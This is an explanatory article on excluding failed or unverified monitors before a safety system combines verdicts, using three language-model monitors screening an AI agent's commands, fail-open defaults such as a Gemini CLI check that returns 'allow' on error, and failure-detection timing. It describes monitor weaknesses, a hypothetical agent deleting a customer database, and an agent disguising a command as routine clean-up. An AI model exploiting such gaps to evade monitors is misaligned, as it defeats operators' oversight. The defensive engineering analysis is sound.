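# Excluding failed or unverified components before a safety system combines their verdicts

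## Components, verdicts and the ways a component can fail

Many safety systems base a single decision on the outputs of several components. These might be temperature sensors in a reactor, flight computers in an aircraft, or classifiers that screen what a language model does. Before the system combines the outputs, it has to check that each component is working and is the one its operators approved, and decide what to do with any that fail either check.

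Suppose an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands, can edit files, run programs and send messages. Three monitors, A, B and C, check each command before it runs. Each returns "alarm" or "clear", and the system blocks the command if at least two return "alarm". Then the server that runs C crashes. When the software that collects the verdicts receives nothing from C, it records "clear", because a programmer chose that as the default. The agent now issues a command that would delete a customer database. A returns "alarm". B is working but wrongly returns "clear", so the command runs. The log shows one alarm and two clears, just as it would if C had checked the command and returned "clear".

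### Why a system uses several components

A component is anything that returns a verdict to the system, such as a sensor channel, a computer, a classifier or a language-model monitor. A verdict is the component's output on one case. It is either "alarm" or "clear", or a score that the system converts to one of the two by comparing it with a threshold. An aggregation rule combines several verdicts into one decision. The example uses a 2-of-3 vote. In general, under a k-of-n rule, the system acts when at least k of n components return "alarm". Other rules average the scores or select the middle one.

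A component that is working properly still makes two kinds of mistakes. It can miss a hazard, giving a "clear" when the hazard is present, with probability p, or raise a false alarm, giving an "alarm" when no hazard is present, with probability q. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes one such component, a classifier that reviews each action of the company's commercial programming agent before the action runs. Anthropic warns that the classifier may let some risky actions through, for instance when the user's intent is ambiguous, and may occasionally block harmless ones.

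Measured values of p and q vary widely. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of misbehaving agents, a language-model monitor caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and raised a false alarm on 5.6% of the others (p ≈ 0.046, q ≈ 0.056). A simpler guard in the same test caught 86% but raised a false alarm on 78% of the harmless cases. Only 8.1% of the cases were rogue, so even the language-model monitor's alarms were false about 40% of the time, and the simpler guard's about 90% of the time.

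Moving the threshold reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports an extreme case in which one guard, tested on 125 hard or ambiguous agent actions, could avoid every miss only with a false-alarm rate of about 100%. The result covers a single guard on deliberately difficult inputs, but it shows why designers look for something better than one component with a carefully chosen threshold.

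Adding components helps because a vote can correct many individual mistakes if the components err on different cases, and because the others remain if one breaks. Navigators knew a version of this from ships' clocks. If two chronometers disagreed, they could tell that something was wrong but not which clock was at fault, and a third usually settled the matter. The choice of k determines which mistakes the vote can tolerate. Under a 1-of-3 rule, the system catches a hazard if any component does, but it also acts on every component's false alarms. Under a 3-of-3 rule, it rarely acts on a false alarm, but it misses a hazard if any component does. Under a 2-of-3 rule, it decides correctly as long as no more than one verdict is wrong, whether that verdict is a miss or a false alarm.

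All of this depends on the components not failing together. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which set out vocabulary that much of reliability engineering still uses, ties the value of multiple channels to the independence of their faults. Identical channels can be enough to protect against hardware wearing out, since separate pieces of hardware tend to fail at different times. They don't protect against a repeatable design mistake, because every copy contains it, so the channels then need separate designs. Three copies of one language model with the same prompt would be identical channels and would have this weakness.

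### What a failed component looks like

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish faults, errors and failures. A failure occurs when the delivered service departs from the correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that can lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. These distinctions apply at each level because each component is itself a system. When monitor C crashes, C has failed, but its missing verdict is so far only an error inside the larger system. The larger system fails when the destructive command runs. Its design determines how it handles C's missing verdict before then.

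A component can be silent, as C is. Lecture notes on distributed systems from UNSW Sydney call this a fail-stop failure if the component's users can tell that it has halted, and a fail-silent failure if they can't. Which one it is depends partly on the system around the component. In the example, the collecting software detected that no reply had come, but it wrote "clear", which hid the crash from every program that used the result.

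A component can also be stuck on one answer. Avižienis and colleagues group this with silence, as two forms of a halt in which the output stops changing, but the two affect a vote very differently. A monitor stuck on "alarm" votes to block every command. One stuck on "clear" never votes to block, and this is hard to notice because a healthy monitor also returns only "clear" while the agent does nothing dangerous.

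A timing failure does not change the content of a verdict. The verdict may arrive after the system has let the command run. It may also be stale. For example, monitor C restarts and works through its backlog, and the collecting software attaches C's "clear" for an earlier command to the one now waiting. The verdict was correct for the earlier command, but the word "clear" does not identify which command it refers to.

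A component can also fail by producing arbitrary outputs. These may be verdicts with no reliable relation to the input, or invalid outputs such as fragments of text or numbers outside the permitted range. In a special case called Byzantine failure, the component sends different outputs to different recipients. For example, if C sends "alarm" to the program that keeps the log and "clear" to the program that counts the votes, a later review of the log won't reveal the fault.

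Finally, a component can be altered, so that it still runs and answers promptly but is no longer what the operators approved. The alteration may be malicious. Avižienis and colleagues list Trojan horses and logic bombs, programs that wait for a trigger before they do harm. It may also come from ordinary maintenance, and they count wrong parameter settings, including those made during operation, as a broad class of faults. For a language-model monitor, the alteration might be a changed prompt, a changed threshold, or a model that the supplier has replaced under the same name. An altered monitor may return the same verdicts as the approved one on nearly every command and differ only on the commands where a different verdict matters.

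### A healthy component that is wrong

Monitor B, which let the database deletion pass, belongs to none of these classes. It was running, it was the approved model, and it processed the command as it was built to, but it reached the wrong verdict. The language-model monitor in *StepShield* likewise misses nearly 5% of rogue cases with nothing broken. These classes also exclude a monitor misled by its input, such as when the agent wraps the command in a comment calling it a routine clean-up. In both cases, the weakness is in what the approved component can do, so checking that it is running and unaltered will not reveal the problem. A deceptive input can mislead several working monitors at once, which is a separate problem from component failure.

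Telling failures from mistakes is harder in practice than in theory. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a description of a guard system for AI agents, notes that guards often go wrong in what they decide, so server health data is not enough to monitor them. The system therefore also records each decision, the policy version behind it and the time it took. The share of commands that a guard blocks can justify a closer look, but measuring the rate of misses or false alarms requires cases with a known correct answer. If monitor C suddenly raises half as many alarms as last week, C may have failed, or the agent may be behaving better.

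The correct answer is also not always available. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, three reviewer personas labelled the same 125 agent actions. The most pragmatic marked 87 as safe and the most cautious marked 45. Agreement among the three was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A monitor that disagrees with two others may be broken, may have a stricter standard, or may be the only one that is right.

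### Three states, of which many designs store two

Each component's output gives the voting system a valid alarm, a valid clear, or no valid verdict. A verdict is valid if it is about the current case and comes from a component that has recently passed a health check, which is any test of whether the component is running and is the approved one. A crash, a garbled reply, or an answer to an earlier command counts as no valid verdict. Software that can record only "alarm" or "clear" has to record a missing verdict as one of the two. The system fails open if it records "clear" and the action goes ahead for that reason, and it fails closed if the missing verdict leads it to block the action.

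The default in the running example is common in real code. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 call sites, places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model and act on the reply. For each site they worked out, without looking at the code, which checks the task required, and then compared these with the checks in the code. Language-model agents did the analysis and human reviewers checked it. One recurring gap was what they call fail-open handling, in which the program meets an invalid or missing reply and substitutes a default or passes the failure on as a normal result. They found 146 such gaps, at 128 call sites in 30 of the 40 systems.

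The clearest case of a failed check being treated as approval is an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, a coding agent. Before the agent acts, the program has a model compare the proposed action with a security policy and decide whether to allow it, forbid it, or refer it to the user. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the program returns "allow". Five of the six return paths in this code allow the action. Two later guards would block the action if a checker reported an error, but they never receive one because this code has already converted it to "allow". STORM, a system that writes research articles, has a smaller version of the same flaw. It asks a model whether the user's topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic if the model refuses to answer or replies with a lowercase "no".

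These counts are a much better measure of how common the habit is than of how dangerous it is. Many of the 146 gaps have nothing to do with a safety check. Weng and colleagues judged 23 of them technically exploitable, and closing the gap would have even narrowed the attack in only one of those cases. But they were looking for attacks, and a monitor can also crash without one.

The third state, a missing verdict, also occurs when people evaluate monitors. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a test of Portuguese-language models in which another language model graded the answers. On two of the six safety questions, the grading model refused to grade any answer, so the category average rested on four questions. The original report did not show this. In *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of content guards, the researchers missed one guard's verdict because they first read the wrong position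 in its output. They determined each guard's verdict by comparing the probabilities it gave to the labels "safe" and "unsafe" at a fixed position. This guard emitted two line breaks before its verdict, so neither label had any appreciable probability at that position. The comparison still favored one label every time, which gave a block rate of zero for a guard that in fact blocks almost everything. The researchers now report the two labels' combined probability and treat a total far from one as a format failure.

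Some designs give the third state its own verdict. A sample policy in *SafeCoEvo* (2026), a method for revising an agent's guards during use, includes the verdict "unknown". It instructs the agent to treat this verdict as evidence of neither safety nor risk, and to proceed only after a separate check against the user's request. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' answers, has one version of its test that lets the judge answer "N/A". The benchmark excludes those cases from the score and reports their share separately. That share was nearly half for two of the judges on one group of test items, which an average score alone would not have shown.

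A guard's third possible output is not always this third state. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) criticises earlier agent guards for their binary output and adds "ask" to "execute" and "refuse". But a working guard returns "ask" to send the decision to a person, whereas a guard whose server is down returns none of the three.

### Liveness, integrity and what to do with the rest

Health checks test for two properties, liveness and integrity. A component is live if it is running and answers the current case in time. It has integrity if it is the approved component, unaltered, and computes what its operators approved it to compute. Avižienis and colleagues define integrity more narrowly, as the "absence of improper system alterations". Under the wider definition used here, a component also lacks integrity if a hardware fault has left it stuck or erratic, even if nobody has touched it. A component that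 answers late or not at all fails the liveness check. A stuck monitor can pass that check by answering every request on time, but it still lacks integrity. Monitor B would have passed both checks on the day it let the deletion through.

A system can respond in three ways when a component has failed or cannot be verified. It can outvote the component, keeping the panel and the rule unchanged and relying on the working components to override whatever the failed one contributes. Engineers call this masking, because the vote absorbs the bad output without identifying its source. With monitor C down, the system in the example would still require two alarms out of three and would still count something in C's place. The system can instead exclude the component, leaving its output out of the aggregation rule until it meets the conditions for re-admission. A and B would then decide alone, and someone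 must have settled beforehand whether one alarm from the two is enough. Or the system can stop, and block all further commands from the agent until C or a verified replacement is returning verdicts.

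## How a failed component distorts a combined decision

The damage a failed component does depends on the aggregation rule and on the output the system records for it. In the example's 2-of-3 vote, suppose that each working monitor misses 10% of dangerous commands (p = 0.1) and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless ones (q = 0.02). Suppose also that the monitors err independently, so a miss by A doesn't make a miss by B more likely. Real panels can be far less independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language-model judges gave about as much information as two independent votes. The figures below for a healthy panel are therefore a best case.

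### One broken monitor in a 2-of-3 vote

When all three monitors work, the vote misses a dangerous command if at least two of them miss it. The chance that A and B miss it while C catches it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The other two pairs have the same chance, and all three monitors miss the command with probability 0.001. In total, the panel misses 2.8% of dangerous commands, compared with 10% for one monitor. The same calculation with 0.02 in place of 0.1 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.12%, compared with 2% for one monitor.

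This is the usual way to rate a voting rule. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) evaluates k-of-n rules by their overall probabilities of detection and false alarm, assuming each sensor decides independently. If each of n components returns "alarm" with probability r, the probability that exactly j of them do so is C(n, j) × r^j × (1 − r)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j components from n. Summing this over j from k to n gives the probability that the system acts. Setting r to 0.9 gives the detection rate, and setting it to 0.02 gives the false-alarm rate.

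If C fails and always returns "clear", but the system still counts its verdict, both A and B must return "alarm" before the system blocks a command. The probability that both catch a dangerous command is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the panel misses 19% of dangerous commands. If C instead always returns "alarm", one alarm from either A or B is enough to block a command. The panel then misses only the 1% of dangerous commands that both A and B miss, but it blocks the 4% of harmless commands on which at least one of them errs.

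| State of monitor C, which the system still counts | Alarms needed from A and B | Dangerous commands missed | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | one if C returns "alarm", otherwise two | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| Stuck on "clear" | two | 19% | 0.04% |
| Stuck on "alarm" | one | 1% | 4% |
| Random, each verdict equally likely | one or two, at random | 10% | 2% |
| Always wrong | two if the command is dangerous, one if it is harmless | 19% | 4% |

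With C stuck on "clear", the panel misses nearly seven times as many dangerous commands as before, and almost twice as many as A would miss alone. The false-alarm rate falls by two thirds, so anyone who watches only for false alarms will think the panel has improved. A monitor stuck on "alarm" makes the panel catch more of the dangerous commands, but it also produces over thirty times as many false alarms, which users will notice quickly.

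A monitor that returns "alarm" or "clear" with equal chance, whatever the command, gives the panel exactly the same error rates as a single healthy monitor. It acts as if stuck on "alarm" half the time and stuck on "clear" the other half, so the panel's error rates are the averages of those two cases, which are 10% (from 1% and 19%) and 2% (from 0.04% and 3.96%). A monitor that is always wrong is worse, because it gives the panel the higher rate for each type of error, 19% and 3.96%. This could happen if somebody swapped the two labels when updating the monitor's prompt.

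C's output affects the result only when A and B disagree. If both return "alarm", the system blocks the command whatever C returns, and if both return "clear", the command runs. A and B disagree on 18% of dangerous commands and about 4% of harmless ones, which are the differences between the two stuck cases in the table. If 1% of commands are dangerous, how the system treats C can change the result for only about 406 of every 10,000 commands, 18 of them dangerous.

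### Exclusion as a change of threshold

Excluding C does not by itself improve these figures. If the system excludes C but still requires two alarms, both A and B must return "alarm", just as when C is stuck on "clear". The miss rate is 19% and the false-alarm rate is 0.04%. If the system excludes C and requires only one alarm, it makes the same decisions as when C is stuck on "alarm", with a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. Reactor engineers call the first setting a bypass of the failed channel and the second a trip.

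The same holds for every k-of-n rule. A component stuck on "clear" never adds an alarm, so the remaining n − 1 components must supply all k. A component stuck on "alarm" always adds one, so the others need to supply only k − 1. Removing a component and keeping k has the same effect as counting it as "clear", and removing it and lowering k by one has the same effect as counting it as "alarm". In the example, the programmer who made "clear" the default for a missing reply had in effect, and probably without knowing it, chosen a 2-of-2 rule for whenever C was down.

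*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for combining sensor reports, advises that when decisions are missing under a counting rule, the designer has to adjust both the number of available decisions and the threshold. If the designer adjusts only the number, an alarm requires a larger share of the available decisions than intended.

Excluding a failed component is still worthwhile, partly because it makes the threshold a deliberate choice. With C excluded, requiring one alarm instead of two catches 18 more of the 100 dangerous commands in every 10,000 but also blocks 388 more of the 9,900 harmless ones. One alarm is therefore the better setting if missing a dangerous command is more than about 22 times as bad as a false alarm. That is very likely true for deleting a customer database but probably not for creating a temporary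 file, and the same system could use different thresholds for the two. It could also send the 406 commands on which the remaining components disagree to a person, if someone is available to review about 4% of commands.

Exclusion also puts the panel into a known state. While the system counts a failed component, the panel's miss rate can be anywhere from 1% to 19%, depending on what the component returns, and it can change without notice. A monitor that sticks on "alarm" may later restart and stick on "clear". Once the system has excluded the monitor and fixed the threshold, its operators can calculate the error rates and decide whether to accept them.

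The last advantage of excluding C is that the system must first identify it as failed, and can then alert someone to repair it. With masking, nobody is alerted, and the panel keeps running with no margin for another failure. If B then also sticks on "clear", the count can never reach two, so the system can no longer block anything. If the system had instead excluded C and required one alarm from the others, A would still be able to block alone after B failed, with a miss rate of 10%.

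Commercial monitoring software lets users choose between these defaults. AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* describes an alarm service for cloud computers that users can set to trigger when, say, two of the last three readings breach a limit. The votes are successive readings of one quantity rather than verdicts from three components, but they are counted the same way. When one reading breaches the limit, one is normal and one is missing, the alarm sounds if missing readings are set to count as breaches and stays off if they are set to count as normal. When all the recent readings are missing, those two settings again give "alarm" and "OK", a third keeps the alarm in its previous state, and the default moves it to a separate state called "insufficient data".

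AWS advises users to choose how to treat missing data based on what a gap means for that measurement. If a measurement should arrive continuously, a gap may indicate that something is wrong, and treating it as a breach can make sense. Some measurements, such as a count of rejected requests, exist only when an error occurs, so a gap means that no errors occurred. A monitor that must answer before every command is like a continuous measurement, and a missing answer is never a sign that the command is safe.

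The third setting, keeping the previous state, biases a command monitor towards "clear", even though it looks neutral. Almost all commands are harmless, so the last verdict before a crash was almost certainly "clear", and repeating it has the same effect as a monitor stuck on "clear". *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) uses the same substitution in experiments on groups of language-model agents that see one another's estimates. When an agent's request keeps failing, the software carries its previous estimate forward. The researchers left these repeated values out of their main summaries of the affected agent, but neighbouring agents had already received them as if they were fresh. In one task, the repetitions averaged at most about 3% in most conditions, though they made up 38% in a single trial. Including them in the analysis didn't change any of that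 task's main classifications. Failures were a larger problem in the other task, where 23 of 135 trials produced no usable observations.

### Averages and middle values

Some systems combine scores instead of counting alarms. Suppose each monitor returns a number from 0 to 1 for how dangerous a command looks, and the system blocks the command if the average is at least 0.7. A returns 0.9 and B returns 0.8. C has failed, and the collecting software records 0.0 for it. The average is 1.7 / 3 = 0.57, so the command runs. Without C, the average is 1.7 / 2 = 0.85, and the system blocks the command.

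Removing a failed component's score from an average changes the result, unlike removing a false "clear" from a vote and leaving the threshold alone. The divisor falls from three to two, so the average stays on the same scale and the old threshold keeps roughly the same meaning, although an average of two scores varies more than an average of three. Leaving the 0.0 in place does more harm than a false "clear" does in a vote. Even if A and B both return the maximum score of 1.0, the average is only 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7 the panel can't block any command, however dangerous.

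The further off a bad value is, the more it also distorts an average. Many programs return −1 to report an error. If the collecting software treats that as a score, the average in the example drops to 0.23. If a monitor's supplier has changed its scale from 0–1 to 0–100, a value of 100 from that monitor would push the average above the threshold for every command.

Taking the median, or middle value, limits this damage. The median of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.0 is 0.8, and it would still be 0.8 if C had returned −1,000. But the median gives only the same protection as a 2-of-3 vote, because the median of three scores is at least 0.7 exactly when at least two of the scores are. With C stuck at the bottom of the scale, the median is always the lower of the two working scores, and with C stuck at the top, it is always the higher. If A returns 0.9 and B returns 0.3, a failed C recorded as 0.0 makes the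 median 0.3, so B alone decides the case.

Every rule for combining verdicts needs a majority of working components unless it has further information. *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of panels of language-model judges, finds that when judges can fail in arbitrary ways, an aggregation rule can stay accurate only if fewer than half of them fail. A failed majority can reproduce any pattern of scores, including the one that working judges would give if the correct answer were different. This limit applies when the system knows nothing about the failures. If the system knows from a health check that B and C are dead, it can still use A.

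A system can exclude a bad value only if the collecting software recognises it as bad, which depends heavily on how strictly the software parses replies. In the judging task of *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, the software accepts the first standalone whole number from 1 to 100, even if the judge has added text that it was told not to write. This recovers many good answers, but it would also extract a score of 2 from a reply such as "I can compare only 2 answers at a time". *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether judges change their verdict when somebody rewords the prompt, is stricter. It records each call as a verdict, a refusal or a malformed output, and stores the raw text of malformed outputs instead of rounding them to the nearest label. Strict parsing is the better default for a safety system because it produces a missing verdict, which operators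 can see, while lenient parsing may produce a wrong score that they can't detect.

### What a verdict is worth as evidence

Votes and averages are shortcuts for estimating how likely the command is to be dangerous, given everything the monitors returned. The standard tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a verdict if the hazard is present divided by its probability if the hazard is absent. For a healthy monitor in the example, the ratio for an alarm is 0.9 / 0.02 = 45, and the ratio for a "clear" is 0.1 / 0.98, or about 0.102. Multiplying the odds of a hazard by the ratio gives the new odds, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 45 and a "clear" divides them by almost ten.

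Likelihood ratios also define corroboration exactly. A second verdict corroborates the first to the extent that it moves the odds further in the same direction. If the monitors err independently, the system can multiply their ratios together; otherwise, it has to calculate a single ratio for the whole set of verdicts.

Suppose again that 1% of commands are dangerous, so the odds before any check are 1 to 99. If three working monitors all return "clear", their combined ratio is 0.102 × 0.102 × 0.102, or about 0.00106, and the chance that the command is dangerous falls to about 1 in 93,000. Now suppose that monitor C has failed and the software has recorded "clear" for it. That "clear" was certain to appear whether or not the command was dangerous, so its ratio is 1 / 1 = 1 and it does not change the odds. The chance that the command is dangerous is then about 1 in 9,500. Anyone who sees three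 clears in the log and assumes that all three monitors were working underestimates the risk by a factor of about ten.

In the running example, the log contained one alarm and two clears. If all three verdicts had been real, the chance that the command was dangerous would have been about 0.5%. Without C's entry, the chance was about 4.4%, or one dangerous command for every 22 harmless ones. If a missed hazard is more than 22 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should have blocked the command on A's alarm alone.

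Abdelkader and colleagues describe an aggregation rule based on this calculation, the Chair–Varshney rule, which adds the logarithms of the components' likelihood ratios and acts if the total reaches a threshold. It is the best possible rule for independent alarm-or-clear verdicts if the designer knows each component's error rates. A healthy monitor's "alarm" adds 3.8 to the total, its "clear" subtracts 2.3, and a dead monitor's verdict adds the logarithm of 1, which is zero. Abdelkader and colleagues note that a report carries no evidence if it is equally likely with and without the hazard, however likely it is. A monitor that returns "alarm" at random half the time therefore provides no evidence, and neither does one that always returns "clear", although the two affect a vote differently.

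This is why a vote needs a separate step to exclude failed components. Counting every alarm equally agrees with the Chair–Varshney rule when all the components have the same error rates, which is no longer true once one has failed. Under the likelihood-ratio rule, leaving a component out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. *Context-Capture Multi-Valued Decision Fusion With Fault Tolerant Capability For Wireless Sensor Networks* (2011) describes a method that, when it detects a faulty sensor, removes that sensor's decisions from the likelihood-ratio calculation and decides with the others.

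The rule depends on measured error rates and on knowing which components have failed. Suppose the system doesn't know which have failed, and all three monitors call the same model-hosting service, which is down 10% of the time. When the service is down, the software records "clear" for all three. If the command is dangerous, three clears appear with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009, either because the service is down or because it is up and all three monitors miss the danger. If the command is harmless, they appear with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.98³, or about 0.947. The combined ratio is 0.1009 / 0.947, or about 0.107.

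One healthy monitor's "clear" has a ratio of 0.102, so three monitors that share this service together give slightly weaker evidence of safety than one monitor known to be running. After three clears, the chance of a hazard is about 1 in 930, a hundred times the 1 in 93,000 calculated from the log alone. Adding more monitors on the same service wouldn't help. At least a tenth of dangerous commands will still be cleared by every monitor, so the combined ratio can't fall below 0.1.

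Most of this loss comes from sharing the service. If each monitor had its own service, down 10% of the time independently of the others, three clear verdicts would leave a hazard chance of about 1 in 13,700. That is worse than the 1 in 93,000 without outages but far better than the 1 in 930 with a shared service.

Checking whether the shared service is up recovers the rest. When the service is up, three clears again lower the chance of a hazard to 1 in 93,000. When it is down, they leave the chance at the original 1 in 100. Without the check, the operators can't tell the two situations apart and have to average over both. With it, they know which sets of clears they can rely on, although no monitor becomes more accurate.

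### The loss of Ariane 501

Both problems occurred on Flight 501, the first flight of the European satellite launcher Ariane 5. The system used a failed component's output as data, and the backup had the same fault. On 4 June 1996, less than a minute into the flight, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructed the causes from flight data, the recovered units and simulations.

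Two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement, ran in parallel with identical hardware and software. The on-board computer steered using data from the active unit. If it detected that the active unit had failed, it was to switch immediately to the backup, provided the backup was working. This is also an aggregation rule, but it selects one output instead of combining several.

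The fault lay in a function that aligned the units before launch. It served no purpose after liftoff, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because the older Ariane 4 had needed it to. The function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value grew too large to convert. The developers had protected four of the seven conversions at risk of this error. They left this one unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80% and partly because they wrongly believed the value could not grow so large.

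The specification required each unit, after any error of this kind, to report the failure on the data line, store the details and shut down its processor. The backup did so about 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition command. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit failed for the same reason. It then sent a diagnostic bit pattern, which the on-board computer read as flight data. The computer calculated that the rocket had swung far off its heading, and it turned the nozzles of the boosters and the main engine hard to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket swerved to an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow, and the aerodynamic load tore it apart.

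The backup did not help because it had failed first. It ran the same software on the same flight, so it encountered the same oversized number at almost the same moment. Like any pair of identical channels, the two units protected the rocket only against a hardware fault in one of them. A third identical unit would have failed with the others, so a 2-of-3 vote would not have saved the flight.

In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996) argues that the designers had assumed, without writing it down, that a failed unit would stop sending messages. If they had listed the messages a unit could send, he says, they would have seen that the on-board computer needed separate programs for flight data and error reports. He accepts that this would not have prevented the loss. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board likewise concluded that the loss was inevitable once both units were down, because the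 rocket no longer had any correct data on its orientation. The computer's misreading of an error report as flight data explains the sudden swerve. The same confusion could have destroyed a later rocket, so Le Lann counts it as a latent fault.

The two analyses disagree about the remedy. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the decision to shut down the processor was fatal. The error had arisen in a function the flight didn't need, and the response to it switched off two units that were still healthy. The Board recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best available data, and the European Space Agency announced in *Ariane 501* (1996) that the units would no longer shut down on detecting a fault. Le Lann focuses on the on-board computer that receives the data. He argues that if designers can't say how a unit will fail, the computer should compare several units and outvote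 the faulty ones, which takes more than twice as many units as the number of failures the system must survive. He also wants the units to differ in design unless the designers can prove the design correct.

The Board's remedy fits flight 501, where the units could have kept supplying usable orientation data. It would be riskier if a unit's orientation data were wrong, because the on-board computer would keep receiving plausible numbers with nothing to mark them as doubtful. Best-effort data are safe to use only if the unit labels them as best-effort and the receiving computer acts on the label.

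## Checking that a component is running and answering in time

A system can exclude a failed component only after detecting the failure. Failures are easiest to detect when the component stops answering, and engineers have several checks for this. The checks differ in what passing them proves and in how long a dead component can stay on the panel.

### Process status and heartbeats

The weakest check is to ask the operating system whether the component's program is still running. This catches a crash almost at once, and the restart can be automatic. Rook's *Monitor Health* describes such a restart as one layer of protection for Ceph, a storage system whose "monitors" are programs that keep its records. If a monitor stops for any reason, the software that manages the machines restarts it. But a program that has hung still counts as running, so a language-model monitor that is waiting forever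 for its graphics processor passes this check and returns no verdicts.

A heartbeat is a short message that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) describes the common version, in which the receiver restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives and suspects the sender if the timer runs out before the next one arrives. A heartbeat shows more than process status does, because the component has to do some work to send it and the network has to deliver it. But it only shows that the code sending it is running. If one part of C's program sends the heartbeats and another part calls the model, the heartbeats continue even when the part that calls the model hangs. Programmers can avoid this by sending the heartbeat from the same loop that produces the verdicts.

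A receiver can also mistake an old heartbeat for a new one. If C writes "healthy" to a shared location and then crashes, the word stays there. *'Mutual Watch-dog Networking'* (2013), a design for very large computers, prevents this mistake with one extra bit. A host computer and its network processor check each other. Each writes its status and sets the bit to 1, and the other reads the status and sets the bit back to 0. Each writes more often than the other reads, so a working writer always sets the bit to 1 again before the next reading. If the bit is still 0, the writer has stopped.

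Chen and colleagues found that the common timer can detect a crash late because it starts when the previous heartbeat arrives, and that heartbeat may have been slow. In the worst case, detection takes the longest possible message delay plus the timeout, and the longest delay is often orders of magnitude above the average. Their alternative uses the sender's schedule. If a component sends a heartbeat every η seconds, the receiver checks δ seconds after each scheduled sending time whether that heartbeat or a later one has arrived. A component that crashes just after sending a heartbeat misses the next one η seconds later, and the receiver suspects it δ seconds after that. Detection therefore takes at most η + δ seconds, however slow the network is. The basic method needs synchronized clocks, but the researchers also have a version that works without them.

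### Why a slow component looks dead

Suppose the system declares C dead after T seconds without a message. If message delays have no upper limit, C may be working normally and its message may arrive just after T. Until it arrives, the system cannot tell this delay from a crash. A larger T makes the mistake rarer, but no T rules it out. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, trace an impossibility result to this difficulty. When delays are unbounded and even one computer may crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the others reach agreement. Language-model monitors come close to this situation because their response times depend on input length and on how many other customers are using the same service.

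Chandra and Toueg accept that failure detectors make mistakes and define two properties that a useful one must still have. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every component that crashes. Accuracy limits how often it suspects components that are still running. Neither property is enough alone, because a detector could be complete by permanently suspecting everything, or perfectly accurate by never suspecting anything. The strongest form of accuracy requires that the detector never suspects a component before it crashes. Chandra and Toueg consider this difficult or impossible in many real systems, so they also define weaker forms that only have to hold from some point onwards.

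Any fixed timeout eventually detects a permanent crash. A shorter timeout detects it sooner but produces more false suspicions. Chandra and Toueg outline a scheme that adjusts the timeout automatically. Each component regularly sends an "is-alive" message. If a message arrives from a suspected component, the receiver stops suspecting it and lengthens its timeout. In many practical systems, the false suspicions eventually stop. For a safety monitor, though, each increase also delays the detection of a real crash, and an attacker who can slow C's messages can extend that delay further, so the timeout needs an upper limit.

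A guarantee that holds "eventually" is also too weak for a system that acts all the time. Chen and colleagues point out that a detector can satisfy such a guarantee even if it starts to suspect a component an hour after it crashed, but that detector is useless to an application that needs many decisions a minute. They measure detection time, and they describe accuracy by how often false suspicions occur and how long each lasts. Accuracy needs both measures because detectors that are right equally often can  make different numbers of mistakes. In their example, two detectors are each right about a running component 75% of the time, but one makes four times as many mistakes, each a quarter as long. If every suspicion changes the voting threshold and alerts an engineer, the detector with fewer, longer mistakes is probably the better choice.

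### What a detection delay costs

Suppose C sends a heartbeat every 60 seconds, the system excludes it after three missed heartbeats, and the panel checks 1,000 commands a minute. On average, a crash happens halfway between two heartbeats, so the first missed heartbeat is due 30 seconds later and the third 120 seconds after that. Detection therefore takes 150 seconds on average, during which the panel checks about 2,500 commands with C down.

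If 1% of the 2,500 commands are dangerous, that makes 25. When the system counts C's missing verdicts as "clear", the 2-of-3 vote misses 19% of these, or between four and five. A healthy panel would miss fewer than one, so a crash of C lets through about four extra dangerous commands before the system excludes C.

A designer can shorten the delay by sending heartbeats more often or by tolerating fewer missed ones, but either change causes more false exclusions. The table is for a network that loses 1% of heartbeats, each independently of the others.

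| Heartbeat interval | Missed heartbeats before exclusion | Average detection time | Commands judged meanwhile | Average time between false exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 3 | 150 seconds | 2,500 | almost 2 years |
| 60 seconds | 1 | 30 seconds | 500 | 100 minutes |
| 5 seconds | 3 | 12.5 seconds | about 210 | 58 days |
| 5 seconds | 1 | 2.5 seconds | about 40 | 8 minutes |

The last column is optimistic because networks tend to lose messages in bursts. Heartbeats every five seconds look like the obvious choice here, but a 15-second interruption is enough to lose three in a row.

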